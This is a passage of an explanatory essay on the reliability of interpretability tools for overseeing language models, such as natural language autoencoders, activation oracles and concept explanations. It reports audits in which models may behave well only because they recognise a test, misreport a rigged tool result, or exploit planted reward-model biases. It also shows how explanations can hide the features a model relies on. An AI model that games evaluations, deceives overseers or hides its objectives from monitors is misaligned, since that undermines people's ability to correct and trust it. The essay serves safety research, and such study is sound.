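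Experiments that edit a description are better evidence, because they test whether its content has anything to do with the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference:

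Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

They then added this direction to the real activation at the line break, with a strength α:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the reconstructor can turn the word "mouse" into a direction that makes the model more likely to write about mice. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because adding "mouse" and subtracting "rabbit" might change the ending even if the model had not yet planned a rhyme. A stricter test replaces the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited text. In Opus 4.6, this had no effect. The plan may be in another layer or spread over several tokens, or the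 reconstruction may lose too much of it. In the older Claude Haiku 3.5, replacing the activation at a layer where earlier research had located the planning consistently produced "mouse", so the evidence for a planned rhyme is stronger in that model.

In another experiment, a system prompt showed Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description of the activation at the end of the formula to refer to a penalty for even numbers, and added the resulting direction to that activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random direction, and it always answered with a number. The edit did not have to contain the desired answer, either as the word "odd" or as a particular number. However, the behaviour itself depended on small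 details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The descriptions have also led people to causes they had not thought of. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the Russian answer. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they confirmed this by finding examples in the training data where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

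### Invented details

Many statements in the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not mention. For the couplet, it quoted a line that was not in the prompt. The invented details are usually related to the text's subject, and statements about the text's general theme are more often right than names or quotations. Statements that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true.

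Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could help separate the true statements from the false ones. They deleted one statement at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. Deleting true statements raised the error more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant statements raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, so the change in error is a poor guide to whether any single statement is true.

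The rate of invented details stayed roughly flat during training, though it should have fallen if true statements help more than false ones. These measurements also cover only statements about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. No comparable error rate exists for statements about what the model was planning or believed.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness follows from what the reconstruction score measures. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

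1. An NLA's score depends only on how closely the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from its description.
2. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs text that distinguishes it from other activations. It does not need to know what the activation does.
3. A statement about what the activation does therefore improves the score only if its wording moves the reconstruction closer to the target.
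4. A false statement can move the reconstruction just as close as a true one.
5. A good score is therefore no evidence that such a statement is true.

They illustrate this with an invented description. It links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry", then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The mention of apologetic words may be enough to locate the state, in which case deleting the part about bad news changes nothing. Replacing that part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words shifted the reconstruction.

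The score does not test whether a description is right about a state's role. A high score does not guarantee that the description names the state's trigger either, because something that merely correlates with the trigger can also identify the state. If nearly every snowy photograph contained a wolf and few others did, a reconstructor could rebuild most of the snow unit's activity from the word "wolf".

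In the editing experiments, changing "reward" to "penalty" altered both the reconstruction and the model's answers, which seems to show that statements about what the model was representing do matter. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words had an effect, but reply that changing a word leads the reconstructor to a different region of the activation space. The researchers learned what the state does through an intervention, by steering the model and observing its answers. A wrong description that led to the same region would have had an equally high reconstruction score.

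They also question how much the steering shows. The added direction may have acted like an extra instruction in the prompt stating that even numbers incur a penalty. The steering would then show that the altered state affects the choice of number, but not whether that state is a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain answers.

The reply seems right about the score, and the experiments don't contradict the fifth step. But the descriptions do contain some information about roles. The word "reward" led the researchers to an edit with a predictable effect on behaviour, and a description about the reader's social class probably would not have. The edits support the descriptions that people tested this way, but they are not evidence for or against the others.

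Šekrst and Geld read the deletion results as further support. All the deleted statements were about the input text, so the test did not cover statements about roles. They also argue that if the score tracked truth, relevant and irrelevant falsehoods should be equally useless, but the relevant ones helped more. This would fit a score that rewards closeness to the right region. The relevant falsehoods could also have helped because they were partly true, since a statement that names the wrong Korean source still conveys that the text is about Korean records.

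Their proposed remedy is to edit only the statement about a state's role and run both versions of the description through the NLA's reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is no evidence for that statement. If it does change, the difference between the two reconstructions is used to steer the model, and the statement is tested by whether it predicts what the model does. A successful result would still have the usual limits of steering. It would also be hard to interpret when nobody can observe the right answer, as when the description concerns a model's unspoken belief that it is taking a test.

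### Starting from false descriptions

The fourth step is that false text can reconstruct activations as well as true text. Denamganaï discusses a 2026 experiment that tested whether training rules this out in practice. Researchers trained two NLAs for the model Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the descriptions used for the supervised start. One NLA started from ordinary descriptions, and the other from deliberately implausible statements about the text. A language model then judged how many of each NLA's statements were plausible.

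| Supervised start | FVE after training | Plausible statements, start of reinforcement learning | Plausible statements, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Implausible descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the implausible start therefore reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Reinforcement learning did little to correct them, and it made the ordinary NLA's statements less plausible. That decline differs from the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in Claude models. The experiment used one fairly small model, and even the ordinary NLA was wrong most of the time, so the percentages probably don't apply to larger systems.

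A false description can be informative if it is false in a regular way. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "Portugal" for every text about Peru and "Norway" for every text about Japan. A reconstructor that had learned this pattern could rebuild the activations perfectly well, while a human reader would be wrong about every country. Denamganaï proves the general point. Let σ be any rule that exchanges each possible text for another, one for one. If the verbalizer writes σ(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor R reverses the exchange before it reads the text, then

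R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = R(z)

Every reconstruction stays the same, as does every score that depends only on reconstructions, but a person reading the text may reach completely different conclusions. Paraphrasing would not reveal such a system, because a paraphrase or a French translation of "Portugal" still means Portugal. The proof shows that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee truthful descriptions. It does not show whether better reconstruction usually goes with more truthful text among the NLAs that people actually train.

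### Knowledge that comes from the verbalizer

A description may also be true without drawing on the model under study. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared two earlier verbalizers, Patchscopes and one trained on LatentQA, with a model that received only the original text and the question, not the activations. They used a standard test of facts, such as a country's currency or the sport an athlete plays. The scores are averages over six kinds of fact.

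| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The verbalizers gained nothing from the activations beyond what the text alone provided. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to recover the input text from a layer's activations, then gave the recovered text to an ordinary Llama model, which also averaged about 0.64. A verbalizer might similarly work out what the text was and then answer from its own memory, without learning anything about the other model's knowledge.

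To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of invented people and asked verbalizers about those people. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the people's names, the LatentQA verbalizer gave the right country for 72% of people. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it was right for 3%, and overall its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the model had learned. With invented countries, foods and games, both methods scored zero. The verbalizers may not have caused all of these failures. A linear probe in a related test recovered only 18% to 38% of such facts, so the activations may have contained little of the information.

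The reverse test, in which only the verbalizer was trained on facts about the invented people, is harder to explain away. The verbalizer was describing a model with no information about them, so it should have had nothing to report, but it gave the expected answers 12% to 45% of the time. Patchscopes with the same trained model did so 24% to 50% of the time. Lucky guesses probably contributed, because each question seems to have had only a few possible answers, but the invented answers could only have come from the verbalizer.

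None of these experiments used an NLA, and all the models were small. But an NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, which makes the two sources of knowledge even harder to separate. In one audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model trained on made-up documents about flaws in the systems that score AI answers. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the fictitious study from those documents, although its own training texts did not include them. Its weights came from the model that had been trained on them. An auditor may find the description useful whichever source it drew on, but it doesn't show that the model used this knowledge when it wrote a particular answer.

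There is some evidence that verbalizers can do better. Denamganaï notes that activation oracles have recovered secrets that researchers trained into a model, even though the secrets did not appear in the conversation. But training an oracle on a model with a secret can make the oracle worse at recovering secrets. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a hidden word, such as "leaf", without saying it. An oracle trained on the original Qwen model recovered the exact word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a copy with a different hidden word recovered it in 71% of cases, and those trained on a copy with the same word in only 35%.

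A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to report it. Undoing the oracle's training in a group of middle layers restored much of its ability to produce the word. Perhaps an oracle learns to disregard a word that is present in every training activation because the word never helps to tell one answer from another. The differences were smaller for copies that had also learned to refuse requests to reveal the word, and the study covers only one model and five words. It still shows that an oracle's failure to report a concept is poor evidence that the concept is absent.

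### What a reader can learn from the text

Denamganaï also measured how much the descriptions help someone who has to decide what is true. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B each processed nearly 100 recorded conversations between people and an AI assistant. A language model wrote a short true account of some aspect of each conversation, then up to eight false versions that altered one or two claims. Another language model read the NLA's description and chose the account that it supported. Some false versions are easy to reject without any evidence, so Denamganaï also ran the test with a description from the wrong conversation and calculated the gain:

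gain = (score − score with wrong description) / (1 − score with wrong description)

For Qwen, the score was 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. When the same judge read the conversation, the gain was 92% to nearly 100%. The descriptions were much more useful for telling which conversation an activation came from, as one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument. Some of the shortfall may be due to limited information in the activation itself. Each description covers a single token near the end of a conversation, and a linear probe on the activation did little better at rejecting the false versions.

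Another of Denamganaï's experiments directly examines the reason for an answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions, sometimes after a hint such as a professor's opinion. Running each question again without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer. For comparison, other prompts gave the same kind of hint for the option the model would have chosen anyway. In both cases the prompt contained a hint followed by the matching letter, so the text did not show whether the hint had changed the answer.

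A linear probe could partly tell the cases apart from the activation just before the answer. It scored 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But none of the more than 1,000 NLA descriptions at that point mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was about to follow. Monitors that read them gained at most 8%, so even where the descriptions were right about the question, they left out what had decided the answer. Denamganaï read the descriptions for only one token per prompt, and a description from elsewhere in the prompt might have mentioned the hint.

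## When accurate descriptions mislead overseers

An overseer who reads an accurate description may approve a model they would reject if they knew how it reached its decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this on law students using a model for bail decisions. The explanations they used matched the model's answers almost every time but could leave out the features it relied on.

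### Permitted features that stand in for forbidden ones

Lakkaraju and Bastani explain a model B by building a simpler model E, such as a short list of if-then rules, that imitates B's answers. The *fidelity* of E is the share of cases on which the two agree, much like the accuracy of a label. They assume that readers will trust B if E has high fidelity, includes the features those readers want to see and omits the ones those readers think B should not use.

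Their first theorem states that an explanation can meet all these conditions, with perfect fidelity, even though B relies on a forbidden feature. The proof uses a permitted feature x₁ and a forbidden feature x₂ that are always equal in the data:

B = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

E = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

E gives the same answer as B for everyone in the data. The answers would differ for a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, but the data contain no such person.

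Real features seldom match perfectly, so a second theorem covers the approximate case. Let L(f, g) be the share of cases on which f and g disagree. Let B₊ be the closest model to B that omits the forbidden features and includes the desired ones, and let r = L(B₊, B). This r is small if the remaining features carry nearly the same information as the forbidden ones. Let E be the best explanation of B when every feature is allowed, and let a be the fidelity lost when an explanation of B₊ must follow the same restrictions as B₊. Then an acceptable explanation E₊ exists with

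L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2r + a

The term r appears twice because the argument goes from B to B₊ and back. If the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with B on 1% of cases, r is 2%, and a is 1%, the total is 1% + 2 × 2% + 1% = 6%. Someone could then give readers an explanation that never mentions the forbidden features and agrees with the model on at least 94% of cases.

### The bail experiment

Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail. They first asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which of the 37 recorded features a model should use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender and to include prior jail time and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most wanted included. This model was a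 readable list of rules, so they could show it to some of the students as a baseline.

In the main experiment, each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, chosen at random. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
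| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Students who saw the third explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw its actual rules. Most of this effect seems to come from leaving out race and gender, since 70% of students trusted the model after seeing the first explanation, which left out both these and the features students wanted. Almost no students trusted the model after seeing the second explanation, though it had the highest fidelity. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most students who saw no mention of race or gender still trusted the model.

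Each group had only about ten people, so the ratio of 9.8 is imprecise. The 9.1% was probably one student out of eleven, and a second yes would have lowered the ratio to about 4.8. The difference is still far too large to be due to chance. These explanations were also designed to mislead, whereas someone who labels a feature is usually trying to get it right. A procedure that rewards only accuracy could still pick a permitted stand-in by accident, but the experiment doesn't show how often.

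Six other students could explore the model interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. The group was tiny, but the result makes sense because these students could ask about the feature that worried them. An overseer who doesn't know what to worry about would get less help from such a tool.

### Newer studies of concept explanations

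Some newer studies look at errors in detecting concepts. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) analyzes whether people rely less on a model's correct answers after it has misdetected concepts in an email or a photograph of a bird. People can often catch such errors by looking at the email or photograph, but this doesn't show them when a model has detected a concept correctly and doesn't use it.

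People may also examine a concept less closely once they approve of it. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) compared precise concepts with generalised, wrong and irrelevant ones. Participants who thought a concept was good often said that it fitted without explaining why.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found signs that experts trusted a model too much. Those who saw the model's concepts but did not correct them followed its predictions 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time, so they must have followed at least 11 of the roughly 30 wrong predictions in every 100. Experts who corrected concepts followed the model's initial predictions 66% of the time and were more accurate. Among laypeople, making corrections increased agreement with the model in every group but improved accuracy only in the group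 whose model was inaccurate, so the ability to intervene can evidently create unjustified trust too.

Showing people the case against an answer may reduce false trust. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust as the share of answers that users judged correct but that were wrong. Explanations that gave both merits and demerits produced the least false trust of the several kinds tested, each shown to 25 people. The equivalent for a feature label would be to show passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

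None of this work repeats the bail experiment with feature labels. Kerrigan and colleagues came closer to the right setting by giving people 30 minutes to explore a news classifier through its SAE features. But they asked which features "correlate" with the classifier's predictions and mistakes, a question people can answer using the tool, so the task did not test whether people would mistake those correlates for reasons.

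### The evaluation-awareness audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Auditors of a large language model can't compare an explanation with the model's actual rules, as the researchers in the bail experiment could. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after it is told that he plans to retire it and is having an affair. In a transcript from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But their natural language autoencoder described the model as thinking "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model behaved well because it recognised a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in real use.

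To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each, and had a grader look for statements that the model was in a test. One such statement was enough to flag the whole transcript. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so they changed conditions that should make the belief stronger or weaker:

- They compared evaluations with real use. The measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding sessions.
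- They steered the model with a direction computed from two matched prompts, one of which stated that the model was undergoing testing. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, an exam question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same every time, although several of the differences were within the noise.

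These predictions could have failed, but they held even where the model wrote nothing about a test. This is good evidence that the activations distinguish tests from real use and that the descriptions reflect the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure and the belief move in the same direction, and they recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

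The 5% threshold is less reliable than it looks. The grader flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. Small errors also add up, because the grader checks each transcript against 50 descriptions and flags it if any one applies. If it wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of transcripts.

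Šekrst and Geld raise a more basic objection. They accept that some state tracks the difference between evaluations and real use, but argue that it need not be a belief about being tested. A state that responded to artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formats would change in the same way. The first two rows below correspond to experiments the researchers ran, and the last two to experiments that could distinguish between the explanations.

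| Change | If the state tracks a belief in being tested | If the state tracks artificial-looking prompts |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluation replaces real use | Rises | Rises |
| The wording becomes more realistic | Falls | Falls |
| A real user pastes in an exam question, and the model has good evidence that the user is real | Little change | Rises |
| A natural-looking request comes with separate evidence that it is a test | Rises | Little change |

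The steering result is somewhat harder to explain away, because the direction came from a statement about testing rather than an artificial format. But steering forces the state to change without showing what normally triggers it, and a direction for the *topic* of testing might have had the same effect. Both of the flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, which suggests that the topic sometimes triggers the descriptions.

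Neither explanation shows whether the state contributed to the model's refusal to blackmail Kyle. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the state in that scenario and see whether the model behaves differently. A team that only wants to find unrealistic evaluations can use the measure without resolving any of this, since it is looking for artificial-looking prompts. Telling a regulator that the model behaved well because it knew it was in a test would require much more evidence.

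### What different uses of a label require

A stable correlate may be enough to flag more cases of a kind that people have already seen. Goodfire's probes for reward hacking, for example, rely on a signal that accompanies the cheating. The usefulness of such a monitor depends on how often the signal appears with and without cheating. Suppose that 2% of episodes involve cheating, and that the signal appears in 90% of those and 1% of the others. About 65% of flagged episodes are then real cases, whether the signal represents cheating or just close attention to how the grader works.

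The calculation is valid only while those rates stay the same, so the monitor's users would need to remeasure them whenever the model or its tasks change. Training a model to avoid the signal would be especially risky, because the model might stop producing the signal but keep cheating.

To flag unfamiliar cases, an overseer has to know what triggers the model's classification. Šekrst and Geld recall an image classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined in 2019. It recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. The label "horse" would have been good enough for sorting more pictures from the same source, but on pictures from elsewhere the classifier could miss horses without a tag and report horses wherever a similar tag appeared. Editing the tag, as with the snow in the wolf photographs, would reveal this before anyone relied on the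 classifier for new material.

Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour by editing a feature needs to know the feature's role. Preliminary work by Goel, Kauvar and Turner in *Circuits Updates* indicates that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. Edits to a whole model raise a similar problem. *Unlearning* methods train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, and a lower score on questions about the subject looks like success. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to examine models that had supposedly unlearned material about cyberattacks, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. "Fails questions about hacking" would accurately describe such a model, but a developer who took this to mean that the knowledge was gone might release a model from which someone could recover it.

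To clear a model of a suspected motive, an auditor needs to know the trigger and the role, and needs evidence that nothing important is missing. During the Opus 4.6 audit, researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately, so an auditor might well suspect deception.

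The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how features contribute to an output. Features for an answer ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed the tool's result.

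The graphs are good evidence of where the answer came from. They are weaker evidence against a plan to deceive, because that conclusion depends on what the descriptions did not mention, and the same method can miss things that are plainly there. In some runs of the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention this suspicion. Sampling can also miss a motive. If 1% of the tokens in a long response reveal it, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about 60% of the time.

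An auditor can also find accurate labels for a model's habits without discovering what connects them. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on made-up documents about flawed scoring systems and taught it to exploit the supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. When AI agents audited the model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they found features for individual biases, including the chocolate one, but none for the idea of exploiting the scoring system. The SAE did not reliably improve the agents' success in any version of the test.

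Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the hidden aim even without access to the training data, but this depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on. When the researchers trained one on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions often mentioned particular biases but never the scoring system. An auditor who read only that layer would have seen many accurate descriptions but no sign of the hidden aim.

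### Usefulness and mechanism

Some researchers think a tool's usefulness for a practical task matters more than a full account of the mechanism behind it. In December 2025, Smith, Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team described their move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now tries to solve safety problems directly and to measure its progress by experiment. In a talk about this change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda names Anthropic's earlier work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence.

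Testing an explanation on a task with measured results can show that it sounds right but is no use, as Huang and colleagues' audit of the 2023 neuron labels did. Overseers also have to make decisions about current models, and a complete account of how one works may be years away, if it is possible at all.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey says it now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people may be losing the ability to monitor models by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now uses tools that turn activations into text in its production monitoring, although the team doesn't yet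 consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is good in the cases where people need it least. When descriptions suggested that a model took its user for a Russian speaker, researchers could look for the cause in the training data. For hidden objectives and strategic deception, researchers know the answer only when they have planted it in a test model, so they have no known answer against which to check a description of a production model.

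They also worry about readers who never see the technical caveats. Anthropic told the public that its method "does speak for itself—literally". A regulator who believed this might treat a description as testimony, or take the lack of an incriminating description as proof that the model did nothing wrong.

They propose requiring more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A known error rate may be enough for someone deciding what to investigate next, but a claim about what a state does should pass an intervention test before it enters an audit. They would also use the error rate for checkable statements as a lower bound on the error rate for claims about the model's processing. This precaution is sensible, but it assumes that claims about processing are wrong at least as often, which nobody has measured.

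For the first three uses of a label, the two positions are closer than they seem, because a good practical task can include unfamiliar cases or measure the side effects of an edit. Success on such a task is evidence about the trigger or the role, even if the researchers didn't set out to study either.

The disagreement is harder to resolve when the aim is to show that a model has no hidden objective. Audits of planted objectives also measure a method's performance, but only on the kinds of objective that researchers thought to plant. The Haiku model had learned from documents that described and named its biases, whereas an objective that arose by accident might have no name that a description could use. Reverse-engineering has the same problem, because a partial account of the mechanism can also omit the part that matters. For now, an auditor who finds no hidden objective can report which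 layers and tokens the search covered and how often the same procedure has found planted objectives, but should not report that the model has none.
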